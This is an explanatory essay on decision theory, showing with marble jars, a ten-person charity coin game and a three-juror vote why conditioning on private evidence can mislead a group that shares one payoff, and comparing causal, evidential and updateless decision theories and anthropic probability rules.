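# Conditioning on one's own observation when a group shares the answer

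## Why acting on one's own evidence is normally right, and what changes in a group

When the result of a choice depends on facts you do not know, the usual advice in decision theory is to update your probabilities on what you have observed, then take the option with the best expected result. This advice is about as secure as anything in the subject when one person chooses alone, but it is much less secure when several people, or several copies of one person, produce a single outcome together.

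In this puzzle, the members of a group all want the same thing and agree on the best plan. Each then privately learns something that, by the ordinary rules of probability, makes a different action look better. But if they all take that action, the group does worse on average than if they had kept to the plan.

This is odd, because accurate information should not hurt people who want the same thing. A short proof of why the advice works for one person helps to find the faulty step.

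### One marble from one of two jars

A commenter in the online discussion *Actually... how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?* gave the following example. One jar holds 18 green marbles and 2 red ones, and another holds 18 red and 2 green. Someone picks a jar at random, and Ann draws a green marble from it without seeing the rest. How likely is it that she drew from the mostly green jar?

Before the draw, the probability that the jar was mostly green was 1/2, called the *prior*. The chance that the jar was mostly green and Ann drew a green marble was 1/2 × 18/20 = 0.45. The chance that it was mostly red and she drew a green marble was 1/2 × 2/20 = 0.05. Ann's observation rules out every case with a red marble. Of the 0.50 that remains, 0.45 belongs to the mostly green jar, so its probability is now 0.45/0.50, or 90%, called the *posterior*. Moving from the prior to the posterior is called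 *conditioning*, or updating. If Ann had drawn a red marble, the same arithmetic would have given the mostly green jar a probability of 10%.

After looking at her marble, Ann may bet on the mostly green jar. She wins 10 dollars if she is right and loses 30 if she is wrong. There are two ways to think about whether she should bet.

She can think about it before drawing, and compare whole *policies*. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation one might make. Its *ex ante value* is its expected payoff, calculated with the prior. Ann has four policies:

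| Policy | Average if the jar is mostly green | Average if the jar is mostly red | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bet | 10 | −30 | −10 |
| Bet only on a green marble | 9 | −3 | +3 |
| Bet only on a red marble | 1 | −27 | −13 |
| Never bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She can instead wait until she holds the marble and calculate the *interim value* of each action, which is its expected payoff under the posterior. With a green marble, betting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = +6. With a red one, it is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 30 = −26. So she bets on green and declines on red, which is the best policy in the table. The two calculations agree, since green comes up half the time and half of 6 is 3.

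### Why the two calculations agree for a lone chooser

The agreement is no accident of these payoffs. Write *w* for a possible world (here, which jar it is), *o* for an observation and *u* for the payoff. The ex ante value of a policy is

Σ*o* Σ*w* P(*w*) P(*o*|*w*) *u*(*w*, policy(*o*)).

The product P(*w*) P(*o*|*w*) is the probability that *w* and *o* occur together, and P(*o*) P(*w*|*o*) is the same quantity. Substituting one for the other gives

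Σ*o* P(*o*) [ Σ*w* P(*w*|*o*) *u*(*w*, policy(*o*)) ].

The expression in square brackets is the interim value of the action that the policy prescribes after *o*. Each prescribed action appears in only one bracket, so if Ann changes what she would do with a red marble, the bracket for green doesn't change. Her choice also can't alter P(*o*), which is a positive weight. She can therefore find the best policy by taking each observation separately, conditioning on it, and choosing the best action.

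If an observation has probability zero, its term drops out, and the policy can prescribe any action for that observation. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) describes this as a technical advantage of the ex ante viewpoint, because someone reasoning from their current situation would need beliefs about being in a situation that cannot arise.

The result extends to long sequences of choices. Mahajan and Mannan (2013), in *Decentralized stochastic control*, explain how engineers use it when a single controller remembers everything it has seen and done. Their example is a device that sends packets of data over a sometimes busy channel and can find out whether the channel is busy only by transmitting. Although a policy has to cover every possible history, the device needs only two facts to decide whether to transmit: whether it holds a packet, and the current posterior probability that the channel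 is busy. For one setting of the costs, the best policy is to transmit in the next slot after finding the channel idle, and to wait until the seventh slot after finding it busy.

It also makes no difference when such a chooser decides. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, note that someone with perfect memory has no reason to decide at one time rather than another. Ann can fix her rule before the draw or decide after drawing the marble.

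The derivation assumes that the payoff *u*(*w*, policy(*o*)) depends on the world and on a single action, taken after a single observation.

### Where the split fails

Suppose Ann has a partner, Bob. Each draws a marble from the same jar without seeing the other's, and Ann puts hers back before Bob draws. Each may then press a button. If exactly one of them presses, the pair wins 10 dollars when the jar is mostly green and loses 10 dollars when it is mostly red. If both press, or neither does, the pair neither wins nor loses money.

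Ann draws green. Reasoning as if she were alone, she values pressing at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = +8, so she presses. Bob follows the same rule, so exactly one of them presses when their marbles differ in colour. The chance of this is 18% with either jar, so gains and losses cancel and the pair averages zero. If they had agreed that Ann would press on green and Bob would never press, they would have averaged +4, the highest average any plan can achieve.

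Ann's 90% posterior was correct and doesn't depend on Bob's rule, but she needed to know his rule to decide whether to press. If Bob never presses, then after Ann sees a green marble, pressing is worth +8 and holding back is worth 0. If Bob presses when he sees green, pressing is worth 0 to her and holding back is worth +8, because Bob will probably press for both of them.

In symbols, the pair's ex ante value is

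Σ*w* Σ*o*₁,*o*₂ P(*w*) P(*o*₁, *o*₂|*w*) *u*(*w*, policy₁(*o*₁), policy₂(*o*₂)).

Ann's choice when she sees green now appears in two terms, one where Bob also sees green and one where he sees red, and in each it is multiplied by what he would do. No term depends on her choice alone, so she and Bob cannot maximise their parts separately.

Economists and control engineers call this a *team problem*. *Role of Externally Provided Randomness in Stochastic Teams and Zero-sum Team Games* (2021) describes its general form as a random state of nature, a private observation for each member, a rule for each member that turns the observation into an action, and one loss function that everybody shares. A set of rules is *team-optimal* if no other set does better. It is *person-by-person optimal* if no member can improve the result by changing only their own rule. Every team-optimal set is also person-by-person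 optimal, but Mahajan and Mannan warn that a person-by-person optimal set may perform arbitrarily worse than a team-optimal one.

One proposed remedy is to imagine a coordinator who sees only what all the members know in common. The coordinator jointly picks a rule for each member, which the member then applies to their private information to get an action. Picking these rules again requires a search over whole policies, which a lone chooser can skip.

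Even when a group shares a payoff, each member can safely maximise their own part if each answer adds its own amount to the total, whatever the others answer. Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, calls such games *additive*. Ann and Bob's game is not additive, because Ann's press can be worth 10 dollars or cost 10 in the same world, depending on what Bob does.

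### Three theories of what to hold fixed

If Bob reasons exactly as Ann does, their choices are *linked*, meaning they match because the same reasoning produces both. Decision theories disagree about whether Ann may take this link into account in what she assumes about Bob's answer while she weighs her own.

The standard test is Newcomb's problem. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) uses it to distinguish the theories. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1 million if a powerful predictor expected the chooser to take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. The chooser may take the opaque box alone or both boxes.

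An agent following *causal decision theory* (CDT) picks the action whose effects are best in expectation, holding fixed everything the action does not cause, including other people's choices. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction has already been made, so the agent takes both boxes and gets 1,000 dollars more than by taking only the opaque one, whatever it contains. If the agent faces the same choice several times without remembering it, they hold fixed even their own choices on the other occasions. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) explain this in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*.

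*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) recommends the action with the best expected outcome given that one takes it. When one's choice is evidence about other people's choices, the calculation treats their choices as varying with one's own. Someone who takes only the opaque box should expect a million, and someone who takes both should expect 1,000, so EDT recommends taking only the opaque box. In the forgetful case, Tewolde and colleagues apply EDT by assuming that if one changes one's mind now, one also does so on every occasion one cannot tell apart from this one, while behaviour in distinguishable situations stays fixed. Philosophers often read EDT more broadly and count a choice as evidence about situations that are only similar.

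*Updateless decision theory* (UDT) picks the policy with the highest ex ante value and then follows it. An observation determines which part of the policy the chooser carries out, but does not change the prior used to select the policy. In Newcomb's problem, UDT takes one box. However, which policy has the highest ex ante value can depend on whether value is measured causally or evidentially. If the predictor works from the chooser's DNA, sampled at birth, a causal reasoner making plans at any later age still plans to take both boxes. Cooper and colleagues therefore measure ex ante value evidentially, and the usual statements of UDT need something similar. Armstrong, whose anthropic decision theory is closely related to UDT, claims only that following it brings certain gains, whether or not it is the ideal theory.

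In a game of Conitzer's, CDT does much worse than the best plan even though nothing about the world is uncertain. A woman wakes on three days, with no memory of the other days, and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if twice, and $100 if three times. Suppose she is sure that her other two answers match each other. If both are Left, pressing Right today raises her payment from $200 to $300. If both are Right, it raises her payment from nothing to $100. CDT therefore presses Right every day and gets $100, although always pressing Left would have paid $200. Always pressing Right is a bad person-by-person optimum. EDT presses Left because it treats today's answer as evidence of the other two.

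Conitzer also gives an example in which EDT fails and CDT succeeds. A fair three-sided coin decides which of two situations, A and B, a person will face. Heads means A only, tails means B only, and edge means both, with no memory carried from one to the other. In each situation the person chooses Left or Right. Left pays 3 on heads or tails and nothing on edge, while Right pays 2 on edge and nothing otherwise. Before the toss, always choosing Left has an expected value of 2/3 × 3 = 2, compared with 1/3 × 2 × 2 = 4/3 for always choosing Right.

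Someone who finds themselves in A can rule out tails, which leaves heads and edge at 1/2 each. CDT values Left at 1.5 and Right at 1, so it correctly recommends Left. EDT, read broadly, also counts the choice in B, because the two situations are mirror images and whoever goes Right in A will surely go Right in B. This doubles the payoff on edge to 4, so Right appears to be worth 1/2 × 4 = 2, and EDT recommends it. This is *double counting*, because being in A had already raised the probability of edge from 1/3 to 1/2 before the linked choice in B doubled its payoff. The error requires both steps, so CDT avoids it by ignoring the link and UDT avoids it by not applying the posterior.

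Researchers disagree about which value should guide a decision when the two favor different actions. *Imperfect-Recall Games* argues that an agent acting as a team should judge each action by its effect on ex ante utility, even when the agent controls only its current decision. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues instead that someone who could have committed to a policy earlier should have done so, but that someone who made no commitment has no reason to decide as though they had never made the observation.

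### When the evidence concerns who one is

Ann learned about a jar from her marble. Other observations give people information about their own place in the world. Schwarz remarks in *Posts on: Self Location* that the senses only ever provide information of this kind. He can see that a red wall is about a metre ahead, but not that Wolfgang Schwarz is a metre from a red wall at a particular time on a particular date. Ordinary conditioning handles such information badly because a belief like "it is Sunday" has to change to "it is Monday" as time passes, and ruling out possibilities cannot make that change.

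An observation is *anthropic* when it concerns which observer one is, or whether one exists at all. Such observations are difficult to condition on because several observers in one world may share them. Suppose a fair coin is tossed. If it lands heads, one person exists and hears a bell. If it lands tails, three people exist and only two of them hear a bell. How probable should someone who hears a bell think heads is?

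Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), one weights each world by the number of observers in it who have one's own observation. One person hears the bell if the coin lands heads and two do if it lands tails, so heads gets probability 1/3.

Under the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), one reasons as if one had been picked at random from a chosen class of observers in one's world, called the reference class. The probability of heads depends on which class is chosen. If the class includes everybody, the chance of hearing a bell is 1 on heads and 2/3 on tails, so heads gets 3/5. The narrowest class contains only observers with exactly one's own observation, so the chance of having that observation is 1 in any world where someone has it. This version rules out worlds in which nobody hears a bell but otherwise leaves the prior unchanged, so heads stays at 1/2.

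The rules all give 90% for Ann's draw. Her observation includes being Ann, with her name and her memories, so nobody has that observation in a world where Ann draws red. Even the narrowest-class rule therefore eliminates those worlds.

Which rule is correct remains contested, and the link with action does not obviously settle it. Conitzer proves that a causal decision theorist who weights worlds as SIA does always maximises ex ante value in additive games, which gives SIA some support. But he also notes that a person can do well by luck with plainly wrong probabilities, and that outside additive games the payoffs are a poor guide to what one should believe. A follower of UDT picks policies by the prior and so will act the same way under every one of these rules, as *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* observes.

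The commenter Psy-Kosh gave a good reason not to blame the group puzzle on this unsettled question, even though some versions involve copied people. In *Actually… how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?* he replaced the twenty copies of one person in such a puzzle with twenty ordinary people, who meet beforehand to discuss strategy and then each draw a marble from a bucket. Anyone who draws green should still be 90% confident that the bucket was mostly green, and that confidence still conflicts with the best plan.

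## Ten people, a coin and an unknown number of deciders

Psy-Kosh's marble problem requires some counting, because the group's prize depends on how many people draw each colour. A 2010 restatement on the discussion site LessWrong produces the same conflict with a coin and rounder numbers.

Ten people want to raise as much money as possible for one charity. They agree on a plan, and then each goes into a separate room. An organiser tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the organiser picks one of the ten at random to be a *decider*, someone who has to give an answer. If it lands tails, the organiser picks nine deciders at random. All ten people find out whether they themselves are deciders, but learn nothing about anyone else. Each decider says "yea" or "nay", and the organiser makes a donation:

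| | Heads (one decider) | Tails (nine deciders) |
|---|---|---|
| All deciders say yea | $100 | $1,000 |
| All deciders say nay | $700 | $700 |
| The deciders disagree | cannot happen | $0 |

If all ten promise to say yea whenever they are deciders, the donation averages 1/2 × 1,000 + 1/2 × 100 = $550. If they all promise to say nay, it is $700 for certain. If some promise yea and the rest nay, the deciders will usually disagree on tails, and the best such plan averages only $355. So they should all promise to say nay.

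Ann, who is one of the ten, hears that she is a decider. The chance of this was 9/10 if the coin landed tails and 1/10 if it landed heads. By the same arithmetic as with her marble, tails now has a probability of 0.45/0.50, or 90%. If all the deciders say yea, she expects a donation of 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = $910. If they all say nay, she expects $700. Yea looks much better, and any other deciders can make the same calculation from the same information. But if the deciders say yea in every game, the donation averages $550, which is $150 less than if they had kept to the plan.

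The person who posted the restatement asked readers which answer was right, and offered no credit for replying that UDT requires nay. Readers also had to find the mistake in the argument for yea.

### Ann's 90% is correct

Ann is right to be 90% confident of tails when she hears that she is a decider. The coin is fair, and she knew all along that somebody would be a decider, but she didn't know that she would be one. Suppose the group plays twenty times, with ten heads and ten tails, and everyone is a decider equally often for each result. Ann is a decider in one of the heads games and nine of the tails games. If she bet privately on tails every time she heard that she was a decider, she would win nine times out of ten.

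The pseudonymous writer Ape in the coat uses a side bet of this sort in the marble version in *Anthropical Paradoxes are Paradoxes of Probability Theory* (2023). Everyone guesses how the coin landed, and personally wins $10 if right or loses $10 if wrong. People who draw green should use the 90% probability for the side bet, which is then worth $8 to each of them on average, but should still refuse the group's bet.

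The figure of $910 is also correct, but it is the average donation when all the deciders say yea *and Ann is one of them*, whereas the group needs the average over all games. Ann is not a decider in half of the games, and in those the probability of tails is only 10%. If all the deciders say yea in those games, the donation averages 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 100 = $190. The average of $910 and $190 is $550, so Ann's posterior agrees with the ex ante calculation once both kinds of game are included.

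A shared policy of yea averages $210 more than nay when Ann is a decider and $510 less when she isn't. She has to answer only when she is a decider, so her calculation always favors yea. The same is true of the other nine people.

Suppose each of the ten keeps a notebook and writes down the donation after every game in which they were a decider. After twenty games of yea, each notebook has ten entries, averaging $910, so the ten notebooks together record $91,000. But the charity has received only $11,000, from ten payments of $1,000 and ten of $100. Every entry is accurate, but the totals differ because each $1,000 donation appears in nine notebooks, while each $100 donation appears in one.

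This is double counting. Being a decider is evidence of tails because tails makes nine people deciders. Each of the nine then credits the whole donation to their own answer, as though the other eight had contributed nothing.

### Dividing the donation among the deciders

One remedy is for each decider to write down only a share of the donation. On tails the share is a ninth, and on heads the sole decider takes all of it. This is *divided responsibility*. Ann keeps her 90% and calculates:

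- yea: 0.9 × 1,000/9 + 0.1 × 100 = $110
- nay: 0.9 × 700/9 + 0.1 × 700 = $140

Nay wins, and the ratio of 110 to 140 is the same as the ratio of 550 to 700. The match does not depend on these payoffs. Let world *w* have prior probability P(*w*), and let the organiser pick *n*(*w*) deciders at random in that world from a group of *N*. Let *u*(*w*) be the donation there if all the deciders follow some shared policy. Ann's chance of being a decider in *w* is *n*(*w*)/*N*, so when she learns that she is one, her posterior for *w* is

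P(*w*) *n*(*w*) / *m*, where *m* = Σ*w* P(*w*) *n*(*w*).

The number *m* is the average number of deciders, and *N* has cancelled out. The posterior grows in proportion to the number of deciders. Ann now multiplies it by her share of the donation, *u*(*w*)/*n*(*w*), and adds up over worlds:

Σ*w* [P(*w*) *n*(*w*) / *m*] × [*u*(*w*) / *n*(*w*)] = (1/*m*) Σ*w* P(*w*) *u*(*w*).

The sum on the right is the ex ante value. Since *m* is the same for every policy, divided responsibility always ranks shared policies as the ex ante calculation does. In the coin game *m* is 5, the average of 1 and 9, and 550 and 700 divided by 5 are 110 and 140. (A world with no deciders drops out of Ann's sum, which is harmless because no answer can change what happens there.)

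The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had devised the version of the puzzle with copies, that dividing responsibility might cancel the effect of updating. Yudkowsky reported the conversation in 2009. He disliked the idea at first but didn't reject it outright.

Others in the online discussions objected that the division is ad hoc. One of them argued that decision theory is about achieving one's goals, not about sharing out credit or blame. If Ann may multiply the payoff in each world by any number she chooses, she can reach any decision she likes. The proof partly answers this objection because it fixes the number. But it also supports the objection, because conditioning multiplies each world's weight by its number of deciders and the division then cancels that factor. This leaves only the prior, so Ann could have used the prior from the start.

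The division has a natural meaning in a slightly different game. Suppose all the deciders answer, but the organiser picks one of them at random and acts on that answer alone. On tails, Ann's answer has a 1/9 chance of counting. If she says yea, her answer contributes 0.9 × 1/9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = $110 to the expected donation, and if she says nay it contributes $140. The ninth is an ordinary probability here, so no theory of responsibility is needed to justify it. The expected contributions would be the same if, on tails, the organiser gave each decider control of a ninth of the money. Such games are additive in Conitzer's sense, so even a causal decision theorist who conditions on being a decider will say nay.

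In the original game, if the coin lands tails, Ann's answer can decide the whole payoff, not just a ninth of it. If the other eight deciders say yea, her answer makes the difference between $1,000 and nothing, and if they say nay, between $700 and nothing. Divided responsibility is therefore a sound way to compare policies that all the deciders will follow, but a poor guide to what Ann should do when the others' answers are already settled. Even if she were sure that the others would say yea, she would still calculate $110 for yea and $140 for nay, say nay, and lose the $1,000 whenever the coin had landed tails.

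She also has to divide by the number of people whose linked answers produce the donation. Only Ann observes that *Ann* is a decider, so if she divided by the number of people who share her exact observation, as one might in the versions with copies, she would divide by 1 on both heads and tails and still get $910.

Even then, the division works only if the number of deciders has raised her posterior by the same factor. Suppose the organiser always makes Ann a decider, and on tails adds eight others. Learning that she is a decider then leaves her probability of tails at 50%. Suppose also that unanimous yea on tails pays $2,000. A shared policy of yea is then worth 1/2 × 2,000 + 1/2 × 100 = $1,050, well above the $700 for nay. If Ann divides the tails donations by nine anyway, she gets about $161 for yea and $389 for nay, and wrongly chooses nay.

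The choice of how much responsibility to take also makes it hard to infer people's beliefs from their behaviour. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, notes that a person's probabilities, decision theory and share of responsibility together determine what they do, so we can't infer any one of these from the decision alone. If Ann says nay, she may believe tails is 90% likely and divide the donation, she may have ignored her observation, or she may trust the others to keep their promise.

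### What each theory recommends

EDT with conditioning recommends yea if the deciders' answers are linked. If Ann says yea, she has reason to think the others are too, so she compares $910 with $700. The double counting comes from combining her 90% credence with the linked answers, as in Conitzer's game with the three-sided coin.

In puzzles with copies, a follower of EDT can sometimes avoid this by adopting the narrowest form of SSA, which may leave the probability at one half. That doesn't work here, because all the rules give 90%, as they did for Ann's marble.

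A defender of EDT may accept the verdict. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that rules such as SIA are justified independently as rules about belief, and that a poor fit with EDT is no reason to give them up. The case for keeping Ann's 90% is even stronger, because it relies only on a random selection from ten people. But keeping this belief does not settle how she should use it. A group of deciders who follow this version of EDT will raise $150 less per game than a group that always answers nay.

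CDT holds the other deciders' answers fixed, so its advice depends on what Ann expects them to be:

| What Ann expects from any other deciders | Value of her yea | Value of her nay |
|---|---|---|
| They all say yea | $910 | $70 |
| They all say nay | $10 | $700 |

The $70 comes from the 10% chance that Ann is the only decider, in which case her nay brings in $700. On tails she would disagree with the other eight and the charity would get nothing. The $10 is calculated the same way.

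Both answers are therefore stable, meaning that no decider has a reason to switch alone when everyone gives the same answer. Team problems call this person-by-person optimality, which *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?* (2025) notes is the same as a *Nash equilibrium* in game theory. Only nay is team-optimal, since all ten could switch from yea together and gain $150. Nay had to be stable because every team-optimal plan is, and Cooper and colleagues cite a corresponding theorem for exact copies.

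*Reflective consistency, randomized decisions, and the dangers of unrealistic thought experiments* (Radford Neal, 2023) argues that this is enough to dissolve the puzzle. Neal discusses the marble version, in which the group's bet goes ahead only if everyone with a green marble accepts it. Someone with a green marble can stop the bet but can't make it happen alone, so the expected gain *if everyone accepts* is the wrong figure for one person to use. If the group has agreed to refuse, each member should expect the others to refuse, and has nothing to gain by breaking the agreement. Neal accepts the 90% without reservation and sees no conflict between it and the plan.

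This correctly identifies a mistake in the argument for yea. Ann's $910 assumes that all the deciders will say yea, which she can't bring about and which contradicts what they have just promised. But the case for nay relies on her confidence in that promise. Suppose she thinks the other deciders will all say the same thing, and that there is some chance the $910 calculation has persuaded them to say yea. Saying yea is better for her once this chance exceeds about 45%. At even odds, yea is worth $460 to her and nay $385. CDT gives the members of a group good reason to keep a sensible agreement, but it also gives them reason to keep a bad one. If these people had settled on yea, each of them would correctly calculate that they should keep saying it.

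A small risk of mistakes does not remove the bad equilibrium either. A commenter on Ape in the coat's article tested the marble version by letting everyone depart from the usual answer 1% of the time. In the coin game, Ann still does better by joining the majority. If each of the other deciders says yea with 99% probability, she values yea at about $840 and nay at $70. If each says nay with 99% probability, she values nay at about $651 and yea at $10.

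One can see the whole problem at once by letting people randomise. Suppose that each decider independently says yea with probability *p*. The average donation is

1/2 [100*p* + 700(1 − *p*)] + 1/2 [1,000*p*⁹ + 700(1 − *p*)⁹].

The first bracket is for heads, when a single person answers. The second is for tails, when the charity receives money only if nine people happen to agree. The table traces the curve:

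| Probability of yea (*p*) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | $700 | $456 | $301 | $202 | $160 | $274 | $380 | $550 |

The curve starts at its highest point, falls to about $160 near *p* = 0.71, and rises to a lower peak at the right-hand end. A group at that end will do worse if it says yea slightly less often, even though it would do better at the left-hand end.

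Ann's causal calculation gives the slope of this curve. If each of the others says yea with probability *p*, her yea is worth 10 + 900*p*⁸ and her nay is worth 70 + 630(1 − *p*)⁸. The slope at *p* is five times the value of her yea minus the value of her nay, because there are five deciders on average. She prefers nay when *p* is less than 0.71, where the curve slopes down, and yea when *p* is greater than 0.71, where it slopes up.

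At the lowest point the slope is zero and the two answers are worth the same to her, about $70 each, so CDT gives her no reason to depart from the worst probability the group could have chosen. Tewolde and colleagues prove a matching result for a single person with imperfect memory. When that person weights situations much as SIA does, the rules that CDT can endorse are exactly the *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points* of the ex ante value, which are the points that pass the standard first-order test for a maximum. Every maximum passes this test, but a minimum where the slope is zero can pass it too.

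Randomising never helps in the coin game, because disagreement costs so much. It can help when disagreement only cancels a bet. Neal gives an example in which twenty people each take a ball from an urn that is equally likely to hold 2 green balls and 18 red ones, or 18 green and 2 red. The bet goes ahead only if everyone with a green ball accepts, and the group then wins $3 for each red ball and loses $1 for each green one. It gains $52 with the mostly red urn and loses $12 with the mostly green one, so always accepting gains $20 on average. If each holder of a green ball accepts with probability 0.9553, the average rises to $21.09, because two people are much more likely than eighteen to all accept, so refusals cancel the losing bet more often than the winning one.

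Neal calls this the optimal strategy, but it is optimal only if everyone has to follow the same rule. People who can meet beforehand could instead choose one person to always refuse a bet when holding green, while everyone else always accepts. That person blocks 90% of the bad bets and only 10% of the good ones. The average is 1/2 × (0.9 × 52 − 0.1 × 12) = $22.80, with no randomising. Exact copies couldn't do this, since they would have no way of deciding which of them should refuse.

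UDT recommends nay in the coin game without using Ann's expectations about what the others will do. *SUDT a toy decision theory for updateless anthropics* describes the procedure, which is to list the possible worlds, the situations in which somebody may have to answer, and the outcome of each policy in each world, and then compare the policies' average outcomes.

The coin game has twenty equally likely worlds. In ten of them the coin lands heads and there is only one decider, a different person in each world. In the other ten it lands tails and everyone but one person is a decider, with a different person left out in each. Nay earns $700 in all twenty worlds, while yea earns $100 in half of them and $1,000 in the other half. When Ann hears that she is a decider, she can rule out nine of the heads worlds and one of the tails worlds. The recipe doesn't use that information, so someone following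 it is never tempted to say yea.

By itself this doesn't explain why Ann should care about worlds she knows to be unreal. The case for including them is that she is choosing a policy for everybody. In each of the nine heads worlds that she has ruled out, some other person sits alone in a room, hears the same news and does the same sum. If the sum leads Ann to yea, it leads that person to yea as well, at a cost of $600. (The same article applies the recipe to a version with a million people, where an observation rules out almost all the worlds that favour the agreed plan.)

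### How the organiser chooses who answers

Everything so far assumes that all deciders answer and nobody else does. If the organiser chooses the answering member in another way, Ann's observation can become useful or stop being evidence about the coin.

Suppose the ten agree before the toss that Ann will answer for the group, whether or not she turns out to be a decider. She still learns her own status, and the donation depends on her answer alone, so she faces the same problem as a lone chooser and conditioning works as it did with her marble. If she is a decider, she should say yea, for an expected $910 against $700. If she isn't, she should say nay, for $700 against $190. Each case comes up half the time, so this policy is worth 1/2 × 910 + 1/2 × 700 = $805. That is $105 more than she would get by always saying nay, which is the best she could do if she ignored her observation.

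Suppose instead that the organiser, who knows how the coin landed, chooses one of the deciders at random, fetches that person and asks them to answer for everyone. An onlooker learns nothing about the coin, because the organiser could have found a decider either way. The person fetched learns nothing either. On heads, Ann has a 1/10 chance of being the only decider, and the organiser is then certain to fetch her. On tails, she has a 9/10 chance of being a decider and then a 1/9 chance of being fetched, which also gives 1/10. So when the organiser asks her to answer, the probability of tails is one half. Yea is then worth $550 and nay $700, so she should say nay.

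| Who answers for the group | That person's probability of tails, if a decider | Best policy | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, by prior agreement | 90% | Yea if a decider, otherwise nay | $805 |
| A decider fetched by the organiser | 50% | Nay | $700 |
| All the deciders, who must agree | 90% | Nay | $700 |

In the original game (the last row), the deciders have the same posterior as Ann in the top row but should give the opposite answer. When Ann speaks for the group by prior agreement, she says yea in 90% of the tails games and only 10% of the heads games, so the group's answer usually follows the coin. In the original game, the people who hear that they are not deciders don't affect the group's answer. If all ten use the same non-random rule for answering as a decider, the group gives the same answer on heads as on tails, even though each decider has good evidence about the coin.

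Ape in the coat proposes a different explanation of why the 90% should not guide the group's choice, in which Ann has two probabilities. As a person who might not have been chosen, she gives tails 90%. But the group's bet depends on what "a decider" does, and there is always a decider, so the probability for that role stays at 50%. Ape in the coat argues that the two can differ just as someone who looks into a room picked at random can learn something different from someone who looks into a room picked in advance, even when both look into the same room.

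This leads to the right decision, but it describes the second row of the table better than the third. When the organiser deliberately fetches a decider, the person who answers has a posterior of 50%. In the original game, Ann was just as likely to hear that she was not a decider, and her only posterior for the coin is 90%. Neal objects to giving one person two probabilities for the same event. Ape in the coat replies that the evidence differs, since "I am a decider" is one event and "somebody is a decider" is another. That is true, but Ann knows both, and the second adds nothing to the first. Using 50% for the group's bet amounts to evaluating the policy from the prior, as UDT does.

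Neal also concedes that, moral scruples aside, somebody with a green marble who found a way to force everyone else to take the bet would be right to use it. This shows how much the outcome depends on the number of people who act on such evidence. A version of the coin game could give Ann a secret override that changes every answer to yea. If the others all intend to say nay and Ann uses the override whenever she is a decider, the results are the same as if she answered for the group, and the donation averages $805.

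If Bob also has an override and follows the same rule, the average falls to $790. Each further person with an override lowers it by another $30, so it is back at $700 when five people have one and falls to $550 when all ten do. All these people have the same evidence and the same correct posterior of 90%.

Bob's mistake is easy to find if he knows what Ann will do. If she is also a decider, his override makes no difference because she will have already used hers. It matters only if the coin landed heads and Bob is the sole decider, or if it landed tails and Ann is the only person who isn't a decider. Given that Bob is a decider, each of these has a probability of 10%. Using his override would lose the charity $600 in the heads case and gain it $300 in the tails case, so he should not use it.

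## Jurors who must agree: when one's vote matters only if others saw something

Bob could tell that his override was a mistake by working out when it would change the result. Economists have applied the same test to voters since the 1990s. Their usual example is a jury whose members all want the right verdict but have noticed different things.

Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol are the jurors, and the defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. Each juror privately receives a signal, "guilty" or "innocent", that has a 70% chance of being correct, whatever signals the others receive. They vote at the same time, without talking, and convict only if all three vote guilty. They think convicting an innocent person is as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so each wants a conviction whenever guilt is more likely than not.

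Ann's signal is "innocent". Conditioning on it lowers the probability of guilt from 50% to 30%, so she would acquit if she were judging alone. But suppose she expects Bob and Carol to vote according to their signals. If either of them votes innocent, the defendant is acquitted however Ann votes. Her vote changes the verdict only if both vote guilty, which means both saw "guilty".

The chance that the defendant is guilty and both of the others saw "guilty" is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.147. The chance that the defendant is innocent and both saw "guilty" is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.063. So Ann's vote matters 21% of the time, and in those cases the probability of guilt is 0.147/0.21, or 70%. She should vote guilty, because one of the "guilty" signals cancels hers and the other still points to guilt.

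Economists call a vote *pivotal* when it decides the result. Ann's vote probably isn't pivotal, but she can suppose that it is because her choice makes no difference otherwise. Counting every case gives the same answer. If she votes innocent, the jury acquits, which is right 70% of the time. If she votes guilty, the jury instead convicts in the 21% of cases where both of the others saw "guilty". That 21% consists of 14.7 percentage points where the defendant is guilty and 6.3 where the defendant is innocent, so voting guilty raises the share of correct verdicts to 78.4%.

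### Why honest voting unravels

Bob and Carol can do the same calculation. If all three vote guilty whatever they see, the jury convicts everybody and is right half the time. Ann's vote is then always pivotal, but she no longer learns anything from the other votes. If her signal is "innocent", the probability of guilt is 30%, and she should go back to voting innocent.

A stable pattern lies in between. Suppose every juror votes guilty on a "guilty" signal, and also votes guilty with probability *x* on an "innocent" one. Each juror then votes guilty with probability 0.7 + 0.3*x* if the defendant is guilty, and 0.3 + 0.7*x* if not. Someone with an "innocent" signal is willing to randomise only if the two votes are equally good, so guilt must be exactly 50% likely when their vote is pivotal:

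0.3(0.7 + 0.3*x*)² = 0.7(0.3 + 0.7*x*)².

The solution is *x* ≈ 0.31. Guilty votes from Bob and Carol are now weaker evidence, just strong enough to cancel Ann's signal. The jury is right 68.0% of the time, compared with 65.8% if everyone votes honestly, but it convicts 14.1% of innocent defendants, up from 2.7%.

The Condorcet jury theorem, a classic argument for voting, states that a majority is more likely than any single member to pick the better of two options. Most proofs of it assume that people vote honestly. In *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) showed that honest voting by everyone is in general not a Nash equilibrium, even when everyone wants the same thing.

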